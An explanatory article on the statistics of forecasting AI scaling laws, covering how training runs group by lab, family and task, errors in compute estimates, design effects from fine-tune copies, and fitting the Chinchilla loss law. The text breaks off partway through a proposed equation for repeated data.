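# Extrapolating AI scaling laws from training runs grouped by lab and task

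## Scaling laws and the groups that training runs fall into

A scaling law is an equation that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Those resources are the model's parameters (its adjustable weights), the text it learned from, and its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the equation to the results, and extend the curve to predict the performance of a model that is too expensive to train without an estimate. Forecasters outside the labs do much the same with published models. Models from one lab share data, code and training practices, and most models are evaluated on the same tests, so the results fall into groups by lab and by test. A forecast can change considerably depending on which groups it uses.

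Suppose a language model scores 30% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, after a correction for lucky guesses, and someone wants to predict the score of a model trained with 100 times more compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a curve to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, then refitted it to subsets of those models. The curve expresses a score p in logits, ln(p / (1 − p)). The last column below uses simple arithmetic to extend each of their slopes over two tenfold increases in compute, with lab and release period held fixed.

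| Models in the fit | Number of models | Gain in logit per tenfold compute | Forecast score, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 67% |
| Ten major labs | 122 | 0.885 | 72% |
| Major labs, half with less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 79% |
| Major labs, half with more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 52% |

Chance accounts for some of the spread between 52% and 79%, but the last two slopes differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference if the two halves are treated as independent. For a model at the frontier, the slope in the last row is probably the best one to use, because its models are nearest in compute. However, it also depends most on guesswork, because several of the largest labs do not publish parameter or token counts, and Mertens and colleagues took those figures from a public table of estimates.

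The gap can be wider when models are sorted by family, meaning models released under one name at several sizes. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions in 91 languages to test two families at sizes of about 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 34.7% to 54.5% between the two sizes, while Apertus, a Swiss family, rose from 38.0% to 38.5%. The comparison is imperfect because only the larger Apertus model is listed among those that ran in a thinking mode. Still, a forecaster would expect the extra size to add about 20 points after seeing only the Llama results, but almost nothing after seeing only those for Apertus.

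### The loss law and the score law

Two equations recur in this work. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the first in 2022 to the training runs behind the language model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it never saw in training. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads). E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A and B set the size of the avoidable losses due to a finite model and finite data, and the exponents α and β set how fast those losses shrink as N and D grow. N leaves some room for interpretation, because the parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues reported do not match the standard formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refitted the law under three readings of N and found that the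 constants barely changed.

Training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens uses 100 times the compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, estimated α at 0.348 and β at 0.366. With those exponents, the 100-fold increase in compute reduces the parameter term to 45% of its former size and the data term to 43%, and leaves E unchanged.

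The second equation concerns test scores:

logit(p) = a + b · log10(C)

Here p is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, a is the level of the curve, and b is the slope, the gain in logit from each tenfold increase in compute. The formula uses the logit because a score cannot pass 100%. A straight line in logits becomes an S-shaped curve in scores, steep in the middle and flat near the ends. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give every model family its own a and b. They also note that most open families come in only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable line. Mertens and colleagues instead estimate one b for all 809 models and let a vary by lab and release period.

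Losses from different labs are rarely directly comparable, because labs split text into tokens differently and test on different text. Forecasts across labs therefore tend to use scores, while forecasts within one recipe (a fixed architecture, data mixture and set of training settings) tend to use the loss law.

### From checkpoints to labs

The smallest unit in a record is the checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Checkpoints belong to a training run, runs belong to a recipe, nearly identical recipes make up a model family, and families belong to a lab. The level at which one counts makes an enormous difference to the apparent size of a dataset. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected 1.9 million evaluated training steps. Those steps come from 485 models, and the models from a little over 40 families.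 (Choshen and colleagues call each checkpoint a "model" in their definitions, one of several places where the vocabulary of this literature shifts.)

Runs within a recipe differ in model size, in the amount of data, or only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. Choshen and colleagues report that changing the seed alone can change the loss by up to 4%. This limits how accurate any forecast of a single run can be.

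Models in a released family have less in common than runs that share a recipe, because labs often change data or settings between sizes and then train the models further for chat or reasoning. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) compared the two kinds of group using bits per byte, a form of loss that does not depend on how a lab splits text into tokens. It found that loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems followed model scale much less cleanly across families with this further training than across Delphi, a series of runs at increasing scales that Held and the Marin community trained with a single recipe.

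Public leaderboards add another layer of grouping, because many entries are fine-tunes (models trained further from someone else's weights), merges of several models, or compressed copies. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that such entries are not independent draws. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, 770 leaderboard entries come from 211 base models. Most of those entries take their token count from the base model, so variants of one base have almost the same compute value. Leaderboard entries also don't always nest within a single family and lab, since a merge can have parents in two families, and a fine-tune by one lab may get most of its ability from another lab's model.

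### Tasks cross the models, and items sit inside tasks

In the usual design, researchers evaluate every model on every task, an arrangement statisticians call crossed. In a nested arrangement, each lower unit belongs to exactly one higher unit, as a run belongs to one recipe or an item (an individual question) belongs to one task. Such records are commonly described as runs "nested within tasks", which is only partly right, because only the items are nested within tasks.

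*INCLUDE-2.0* has both nested and crossed groups. Each question belongs to one language and each model to one family, while every model answers every question, once in the original language and once in English. Romanou and colleagues fit a regression with separate terms for family, language and question, and let the effect of model size differ by family. They point out that the confidence intervals would be too narrow without those terms. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a similar structure for generated mathematics problems, with an extra level between family and answer because some models ran both with and without reasoning. *DEPART* (2026) notes that psycholinguists have fitted crossed statistical models like these for years.

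The two structures carry different errors. A badly worded question lowers every model's score, and adding more models does not average that out. But when two models answer the same questions, the shared difficulty largely cancels from the comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this cancellation needs a term for each question, and that a term for the cluster of related questions cannot replace it. In a scaling curve, difficulty that all models share mainly shifts the level a. Questions that respond differently to scale are a bigger problem because they change the slope b, which makes a forecast depend on which questions the test contains.

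Groups in real records are often crossed in principle, but most combinations have no data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 results from 1,117 tasks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools. Crossing every task, model and scaffold would give about 784,000 combinations, and the data cover less than 4% of them. If labs choose which combinations to test and report the tests that suit them, the gaps are not random.

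### When groups are exchangeable

Any method that uses data from one group to draw conclusions about another relies on exchangeability. Units are exchangeable if, given what the statistical model already includes, reordering their labels in any way does not change the joint probability distribution of their values. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, because runs of one recipe can all share that recipe's good or bad luck and still be exchangeable with each other.

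Training runs that differ only in their random seed can plausibly be treated as interchangeable. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) trained 72 language models, three seeds for each of 24 combinations of training conditions, and modeled each run's deviation from its combination's average as a draw from one normal distribution shared by all runs. Shuffling the three seed numbers within a combination would give no reason to expect a different result from any run.

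A volunteer's fine-tune of a small open model and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are not exchangeable, because swapping their labels would change what we expect of each. Including compute in the equation removes the most obvious difference, but the fine-tune still inherits its abilities from a base model, and the slopes in the table above suggest that small and large models gain from compute at different rates. One can add more terms until the residuals look exchangeable, or leave the fine-tune out.

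Labs and families fall somewhere between. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes its families as a "working grouping", not a probability sample from all possible families. That description seems right. The intervals such a model produces hold if the next family resembles the earlier ones, and the data cannot guarantee this.

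There are three broad ways to treat the groups. A pooled model ignores them and fits one curve to all runs. Separate fits give each group its own curve, using only that group's runs. A multilevel model also gives each group its own curve but assumes the curves come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a group with few runs also uses data from the other groups. Complete pooling is hard to defend across model families because Choshen and colleagues found that all five constants of the loss law often differ dramatically between them. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measured the error of small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and found that it followed the same form of curve in five families but with different slopes. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the fastest-improving family and by 0.93 in the slowest.

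### Four forecast targets

"The next model" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The relevant evidence for forecasting a larger run is smaller runs of the same recipe, plus a few repeated seeds to measure the noise. Other labs' runs hardly matter. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 Delphi runs to forecast seven larger ones, the largest with 333 times more compute than any run in the fit. A plain loss law missed by an average of 0.149 nats of loss, and the Delphi team's own earlier forecast by 0.018. Adding a machine-learned correction to the loss law reduced the average error to 0.009, though the error for the largest run was 0.032. So much depends on the fitting method even when the runs share a recipe. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for curves that matched the data from four published ladders at least as well as the standard fit. When they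 extrapolated those curves to 300 times the largest observed compute, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most and least optimistic curves.

When a known lab trains a new family, it changes the recipe, so the forecaster needs several earlier families from that lab to see how much its results vary. Mertens and colleagues found wide variation even after allowing for lab and release period. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from their compute as models at the 10th percentile would from 41 times more. One early run of the new family can help. Choshen and colleagues borrowed the model-size constants A and α from another family and predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMO model to within 1%, using only checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMO model. The same method was off by 37% for OPT, when they extrapolated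 from 8.7 to 175 billion parameters.

When forecasting a model from a lab with no earlier runs in the data, adding more labs helps more than adding more runs. A regression that fits a fixed constant for each known lab has none for the new lab, so the forecaster has to assume a distribution for the labs' constants and estimate its spread. With ten labs whose constants are normally distributed, the estimated spread would have a relative standard error of about 24% even if each constant were known exactly, so a thousand more fine-tunes from the same labs would not bring the error below that.

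The best model from any lab at a future date is a maximum, so a forecast of it depends on how many labs will be trying. The expected best of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of a hundred is 2.5 above it. The forecast also depends on how much compute the labs will buy and how far methods will improve by then. In the data that Mertens and colleagues used, the top scorers in the first and last periods were Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute and scored 84.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 70B. Their regression attributes a gain of 2.9 logits to compute, 0.7 to shared progress in methods and 0.3 to the change of lab, which together would have put GPT-4.5 at about 95%. It scored lower because it was a less efficient model by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's.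 The regression also excludes reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering, but a forecast of today's best model can hardly leave them out.

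## Assembling the record of runs and counting how much independent evidence it holds

The most orderly record a forecaster can use is a controlled grid, such as the Delphi runs. One lab trains a series of models, varying their size and data while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed. The lab knows the compute of each run and can report the runs that went badly as well as the others. But it has to pay for every run, so most grids stop well below the compute of a frontier model. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that controlled studies are rigorous but expensive, and tend to change only one aspect of the recipe. A grid from one lab also provides no evidence about how labs differ.

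Public leaderboards cover many more labs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, to which anyone could submit a model. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* puts the total at over 11,000 models since 2023. Their scores don't all come from the same tests, because the company introduced a harder set in June 2024. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached the human baseline on several of the old tests, and that some newer models showed signs of contamination (training on test material). The leaderboard closed in March 2025, so it has no models released since. It also lacks closed models and several of the largest open ones. It lists parameter counts but not training tokens, which are needed to calculate compute, so Mertens and colleagues had to collect token counts by hand from model pages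 and papers.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, keeps databases that include closed models. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the main database gives training compute for 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%) and lists fine-tuning compute separately for only 7%. The total includes image models and some very old systems, so coverage of recent language models may differ. Where a family comes in several sizes, Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives preference to the version that used the most compute. That rule is reasonable for a catalogue of important models, but it leaves out the smaller models needed to estimate a slope within a family.

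### Missing compute figures

Little is public about the training compute of closed models released in 2026. A table by Epoch AI covering releases up to May 2026 gives no compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark. It also gives none for some open models, such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. Anyone with the weights can count a model's parameters, but the weights don't reveal how many tokens it was trained on. Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five large developers use for research, training and inference in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Those figures cover whole companies, so they give only an upper limit on the compute used in a single run.

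When a lab doesn't report a model's training compute, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's architecture and data. Its other main method multiplies chip time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed a real training run achieves, typically 30–50%. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, the two methods give similar results, 8.4 × 10^23 and 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Most closed models are released without enough detail for either calculation, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives each record a confidence grade. Each grade has a 90% range, from within a factor of 3 either way for the highest grade to a factor of 31 for the lowest. GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, has the lowest grade, "Speculative". Its range of about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP includes the 5.8 × 10^24 that the same table lists for the open model Kimi K2.5.

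Random errors in compute flatten the fitted slope as well as widen the forecast interval, because they move points sideways on the graph. If the errors are independent of the true values, the slope shrinks by the factor V / (V + U), where V is the variance of true log compute across models and U is the variance of the errors. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 in log10 compute. The table applies this spread to each of Epoch AI's grades in turn, assuming every model in the record has that grade.

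| Confidence grade | 90% range either way | Fitted slope as a share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 91% |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 71% |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 52% |

The loss would be greater in a fit to frontier models alone, because their compute varies less. Errors may also be in the same direction for all of a lab's models. If an analyst underestimates how much data a lab uses, all of its models look more efficient than they are.

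Epoch AI sometimes estimates a closed model's training compute from its test scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. Including such an estimate in a regression of scores on compute is circular, since the model lies near the curve by construction. An unusually efficient model would look like one trained with more compute. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of such analyses, and its database has a field for filtering them. Epoch AI warns that a figure labeled "Speculative" may also rest on partial hardware information or leaks.

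Mertens and colleagues took figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai's public table of estimates. They refitted their regression to the other 793 models and found the same broad pattern. This supports their estimate of the slope among open models, but it is much weaker evidence about the frontier, because the refit leaves out most of the large closed models that a frontier forecast depends on.

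### Copies of one base model

Pseudo-replication is the error of counting repeated measurements of one thing as separate, and Hardy and colleagues apply the term to the fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies on leaderboards. If a base model had unusually good data, twenty fine-tunes of it would probably all score above the curve. Treating them as twenty training runs in a regression counts them as twenty pieces of evidence when there is little more than one. It also gives more weight to the base models that volunteers modify most often.

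Even without fine-tunes, a table can have more rows than models. Claude Opus 4.6 has at least five rows in Epoch AI's table, one for each setting of how long the model may think, and Kimi K2.5 has separate rows for two hosting companies.

The copies are hard to remove because the labels that identify them are unreliable. The leaderboard relied on contributors to tag their merges. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, a user named fblgit complained that some had not, and cited a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Hugging Face's staff offered to flag the cases that users reported. Epoch AI's database lists a base model for 19% of its records, but a blank may mean that the lab trained the model from scratch or that nobody recorded its origin.

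### Links between labs, and runs that nobody sees

Models from different labs can share errors too. In distillation, a lab trains a model on the outputs of another model, the teacher. If two labs use the same teacher, their models may share its strengths and gaps, and their compute figures normally exclude the teacher's compute. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's efficiency, but their data do not show which models were distilled from which teachers.

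Shared web data create a similar link. Liu and colleagues found that details of architecture and training data improved predictions of test scores by 3–28% over size and token count alone. If data quality affects scores, models trained on the same corpus by different labs will tend to deviate from the curve in the same direction. The overlap is hard to measure because few developers release their full training text. To estimate the data mix without that text, Liu and colleagues had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 passages with no prompt and classified the results. Where the real mix was known, the share of web text in these passages had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual share. The method can estimate broad proportions, but two models with 60% web text may have been trained on different pages.

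Scores also depend on who ran the test and how. Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from a second leaderboard that includes scores reported by the developers. In their check on mathematics, some models received four worked examples before each question and others received none. According to *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 59 benchmarks, some run by Epoch AI and others by outside groups or the developers. The index keeps each model's highest score across settings, so a model that more people have tested in more ways gets more chances at a high score.

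An agent's score can depend almost as much on its scaffold, the software around the model, as on the model itself. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 168 problems with one scaffold and 317 with another. In the five cases where the same model and scaffold appeared more than once, the median range of scores was 5.4 points. The paper also fitted separate effects for models and scaffolds and found ranges of similar size, but that fit is fragile because it estimates 16 constants from only 20 combinations. Entries from different labs that use the same scaffold therefore share part of their error.

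The record also leaves out most of the runs labs make. Epoch AI compared total research compute with final training runs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using documents from their January 2026 stock-market listings. Labs rarely publish such accounts, and outsiders generally see only the models that labs release. If labs discard their bad runs, the curve describes only successful ones, and its forecasts will be too optimistic for a run whose outcome is still unknown.

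The estimated slope also changes if labs are more selective at some sizes than at others. Suppose a lab trains five candidates at a small size and releases the best, but can afford only one run with 100 times the compute. If candidates of one size differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, the best of five will average 0.23 logits above the mean, which makes the estimated slope 0.12 logits too low per tenfold increase in compute. The slope would instead be too high if labs cancelled disappointing large runs and published all their small ones.

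Epoch AI's criteria for a "notable" model probably flatten the slope too. A model that was expensive enough to train qualifies whether or not it performs well, while a cheaper one usually needs a state-of-the-art result, many citations or a large number of users.

### The design effect

The cost of correlated rows depends on where they lie on the compute axis. An estimated slope is a weighted sum of the errors, in which each row's weight is proportional to the distance between its log compute and the average. Two rows with similar errors do the most damage when they lie on the same side of the average, because their errors then push the slope the same way. On opposite sides, the errors partly cancel. For groups of equal size, the variance of the slope exceeds the value for independent rows by a factor known as the design effect:

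design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρx · ρe

Here m is the number of rows in each group, ρx is the correlation in log compute between two rows of the same group, and ρe is the correlation between their errors, which are what the curve leaves unexplained. Dividing the total number of rows by the design effect gives the effective number of observations, which is the number of independent rows that would estimate the slope equally well.

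If either correlation is zero, the design effect is 1 and grouping doesn't make the slope estimate less precise. If both are 1, the design effect is m, and extra runs in a group add no information about the slope. The design effect can also fall below 1. When every lab trains the same ladder of sizes, ρx is −1 / (m − 1) and the design effect is 1 − ρe. An error that raises all of one lab's models then shifts the level of the curve but doesn't change its slope, which is a good reason to value families with many sizes.

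Fine-tunes are close to the worst case because entries from one base model have almost the same compute, which puts ρx close to 1. The data of Mertens and colleagues contain 770 leaderboard entries from 211 base models, so m averages about 3.65. With ρe at 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 2.65 × 1 × 0.8, or about 3.1, and the 770 entries are equivalent to about 247 independent observations.

| Assumed error correlation ρe | Design effect | Effective observations | Standard error relative to independent rows |
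|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 503 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 331 | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 247 | 1.8 times |
| 1.0 | 3.6 | 211 | 1.9 times |

The value of 0.8 is an assumption. An analyst with the data can estimate ρe by comparing how much residuals vary within base models and between them, and the estimate will differ from test to test. Hardy and colleagues found that tuning choices strongly affect scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, so the residuals of fine-tunes from one base model should be less alike on IFEval than on a test of knowledge.

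The calculation also assumes that every base model has the same number of entries, but popular ones have far more than others. When group sizes differ, m becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of rows. Suppose ten popular bases had 40 entries each and the other 201 shared the remaining 370 equally. The average would still be 3.65, but m would be about 21.7. At ρe = 0.8, the design effect would be 17.5, leaving 44 effective observations. Keeping one entry per base model and discarding the other 559 would then give a much more precise slope.

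Counting base models as independent still overstates the independent evidence, since many come from the same lab or family. Compute varies more within a lab than among copies of one model, so ρx is lower when runs are grouped by lab, but the groups are larger.

### Choosing rows and standard errors

The simplest remedy is to keep one row per base model. Liu and colleagues did this with 92 models, excluding fine-tunes, merges and anything with further training after the original run. They also required each model to have a distinct combination of architecture and training data, so a second run from different starting weights did not count. This works well for questions about the original training but is less suitable for forecasting the products that labs sell, nearly all of which have had further training. Using the best fine-tune of each base as its row would favour popular bases, because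 the best of forty attempts will usually beat the best of two.

Weighting each entry by one divided by the number of entries from its base model keeps all the rows and makes every base model count equally. The fit then effectively uses each base model's average score, which smooths out some of the noise from individual fine-tunes. The analyst still has to calculate the standard error from the 211 groups, because software that treats the 770 rows as independent will report too much precision.

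With a random intercept for each base model, the regression can estimate how strongly entries from the same base agree and give them less weight the more they do. A separate fixed intercept for each base would be a mistake because compute hardly varies within a base model. The fixed intercepts would absorb nearly all the differences in compute and leave almost nothing from which to estimate a slope. Hardy and colleagues use random terms for contributors in their scaling analysis. Those terms account for the habits of each contributor, but not for the similarity between entries from two volunteers who fine-tune the same Llama model.

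Mertens and colleagues instead cluster their standard errors by developer, which changes the stated uncertainty of the fitted slope but not the slope itself. The method adds up the weighted errors within each lab before squaring them, so it allows for any pattern of correlation inside a lab. It also assumes that labs are independent of one another, which distillation and shared data make doubtful. If a fine-tune is listed under the volunteer who uploaded it, it also falls in a different cluster from its base model. Clustering by both lab and base model would account for the correlation between the two.

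Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few labs, which weakens the evidence that the major labs' low-compute and high-compute models have different slopes. Mertens and colleagues found a difference in slopes 2.36 times its standard error, above the usual 5% cutoff of 1.96, but at most seven labs contribute to the low-compute half and ten to the high-compute half. A rough allowance for the number of labs raises the cutoff to about 2.27, and correcting any downward bias in the standard errors could bring the ratio below that.

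The standard errors of the lab constants are even less trustworthy. Fitting a constant for each lab forces that lab's residuals to sum to zero, so the clustered formula leaves out most of the noise in the constant. In the full sample, Nvidia's constant has a standard error of 0.070. Individual models from the major labs scatter around the curve by about 0.5 logits, so a standard error that small would require about 50 independent Nvidia models, but all ten major labs together have only 122 models. When there are few labs, a wild cluster bootstrap often gives better tests of the slope. It randomly flips the signs of whole labs' residuals and refits the curve each time, but seven labs allow only 128 combinations of signs.

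## Fitting a scaling law inside one training recipe

A lab that trains its own grid of models avoids most of the problems with public records. It still has to fit the loss law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to small runs and extrapolate to a large one.

The fitted constants depend on everything the lab held fixed. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) lists these factors as the architecture, the mix of training data, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule (how large a step training takes at each stage), the batch size and the method of choosing settings. The equation has no term for them, so their effects end up in the constants. When Bryant and Liu refitted a published grid by Gadre and colleagues, they kept only 35 of its 104 rows, because the others came from models trained on different text.

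Borrowing one constant without its partner is also risky. A is the size of the parameter term for a model with one parameter, millions of times smaller than any model in the data, so a small change in α requires a large change in A to fit the same data. B and β are linked in the same way. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, the standard error is about 5% of the estimate for β and 62% for B. Combining that paper's B of 2,085 with Hoffmann and colleagues' β of 0.285 gives a data term of 1.53 nats at 100 billion tokens, whereas each paper's own pair gives 0.20 and 0.30 nats, respectively. Choshen and colleagues found similar links across published families, where three combinations of the five constants account for 99.5% of their variation.

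### Choosing the runs

Model size and the amount of training data have to vary separately across runs. If every run used 20 tokens per parameter, the avoidable losses from limited model size and limited data would shrink together, and the fit could barely separate them. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, including series in which model size varied while compute stayed fixed.

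Few labs can afford 400 runs for a forecast. Choshen and colleagues consider five models a safe minimum, and advise spending any extra budget on new sizes instead of repeated seeds, because a model of a new size also has a new seed. Models close to the target in size usually improve the forecast, but adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of research models, made some forecasts worse. Cross-validation within the family did not identify that model as unusual.

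Small models also need more careful tuning than large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after trying random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could not estimate a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the performance of models of up to 268 million parameters. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a lab tried the same small number of combinations at every size, its smallest models would fall furthest short of their best loss, and the fitted curve would probably overstate the benefit of scale.

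### Minimising the error

Many of these fits follow the procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues set out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It looks for the constants that minimise

Σ Huber_δ(log L̂ − log L)

where L̂ is the predicted loss of a run, L is its observed loss, and the sum covers all runs. Taking logs makes the errors proportional, so a residual of 0.01 is a miss of about 1% whatever the loss. The Huber function equals r²/2 for a residual r no larger than δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) beyond that. It stops a few bad runs from dominating the fit. With δ at 0.001, a miss of 5% costs about 99 times as much as a miss of 0.1%, while under squared errors it would cost 2,500 times as much.

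The choice of δ also affects how the fit treats ordinary runs. Most runs miss the curve by more than 0.1%, so with Hoffmann and colleagues' δ of 0.001, the fit comes close to minimising absolute errors. Bryant and Liu set δ at 0.05, so their fit treats all but the largest misses as ordinary least squares would.

An optimizer that starts from one set of constants can get stuck in a local minimum. *Chinchilla Scaling* therefore uses a grid of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best fit, while Bryant and Liu use 30 random ones. They also divide N and D by their geometric means before fitting. The coefficients then give the size of each term in the middle of the data, which makes them easier to estimate separately from the exponents.

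A close fit to small runs is weak evidence that a scaling law will predict a large one, so the usual test is to leave out the runs that used the most compute and predict them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) did this across compute gaps of up to 1,024 times. The average Huber loss rose from 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ on the fitted runs to 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ on the runs left out. With the Huber threshold δ set to 0.001, those values correspond to typical errors of about 0.9% and 9%. The paper proposes a rival to the Chinchilla law, but its experiments used the data and optimizer that gave the Chinchilla law its best results.

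### The Chinchilla intervals

Analysts usually estimate intervals for the fitted constants with a bootstrap. They draw runs at random with replacement to make a sample the size of the original data, refit the curve, repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, and report a range such as the middle 80% of the results. This works only if every refit converges, and in the original Chinchilla analysis the refits did not converge.

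Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent β/(α + β), which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, who wrote *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original runs, so they recovered 245 of them from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. After dropping five outliers with very little data for their size, they obtained a standard error of 0.018 for the exponent and an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than the original. An interval as narrow as the original would have needed about 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

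One of the original paper's lead authors then explained that the team had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it makes the total hundreds of times smaller, so further improvements looked negligible and the optimizer stopped early. This happened in both the main fit and the bootstrap. The bootstrap refits agreed closely because their constants had barely moved from their starting values.

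The paper introduced a separate error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Even without rounding, the original constants fit the recovered data less well than the new ones, and the two sets' predictions diverge outside the range of the data. The table compares them for three model sizes.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from original constants, unrounded | Loss from refitted constants |
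|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 2.635 | 2.633 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.806 | 1.886 |

The original constants imply using about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants imply about 20, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla and the results of the paper's other two estimation methods. The correction therefore left the practical advice unchanged, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found that advice robust. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, later decoded the chart automatically and reproduced the corrected interval, which supports Besiroglu and colleagues' reading of the chart but adds no new training runs.

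### Checkpoints, seeds and the 4% error

Choshen and colleagues tested the loss law on a much wider range of models. They fitted over 1,000 laws to families of at least three models, leaving out the largest model in each family, and compared the predictions with that model's measured loss over the last 30% of its training. The best average error they typically obtained was 4%. They argue that much lower errors should not be expected, because changing the seed can move the loss by nearly as much, and they found no widely adopted change to training with an effect below 4%. As a baseline, assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%.

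The 4% error is typical of forecasts for public families, but it is not a hard limit, since the error for OLMO is much smaller. Near the frontier, 4% is a large error because most of the loss is the floor E. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, 100 times more compute lowers the loss by 4.4%, from 1.974 to 1.886, so a forecast with a 4% error could miss almost all of the improvement.

Choshen and colleagues got better forecasts when they fitted the law to checkpoints from throughout training, not just from its end. Leaving out checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens also helped, reducing errors for some OPT and Pythia models from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

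Checkpoints help because each run records the loss at many values of D. A run with a lucky seed tends to have a slightly low loss at every checkpoint, which shifts its curve without changing the shape much, so the checkpoints are informative about β. They add very little about α, because every checkpoint in a run has the same number of parameters, which makes ρx equal to 1 for model size in the design-effect formula. Suppose a lab has five runs with 100 checkpoints each, and the errors within a run have a correlation of 0.9. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.9, or about 90, so the 500 checkpoints give as much information about the effect of size as about 5.5 independent observations.

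A bootstrap should resample whole runs. Bryant and Liu resample individual measurements, but the 300 losses in one of their experiments came from only 30 long runs, so their intervals for that experiment are probably too narrow.

The learning-rate schedule creates another problem. Labs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint from halfway through a long run will look worse than a model whose training was planned to end there. Choshen and colleagues assume this difference is negligible. Bryant and Liu avoid it in three of their own experiments by keeping the rate constant in one long run, branching off short runs that lower it, and using only the branches' final losses. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues report that lowering the rate cut the squared error of their forecasts by 98%. This favours branches where a lab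 can run them. Someone working with other people's models has to use ordinary checkpoints and accept some bias.

### Repeated data and the choice of equation

The loss law assumes that a model sees each token once. A lab that runs short of good text may go over it several times, and the law cannot distinguish a billion new tokens from a billion repeated ones. Bryant and Liu propose a replacement:

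L = E + (L₀ − E) · h / (1 + h)

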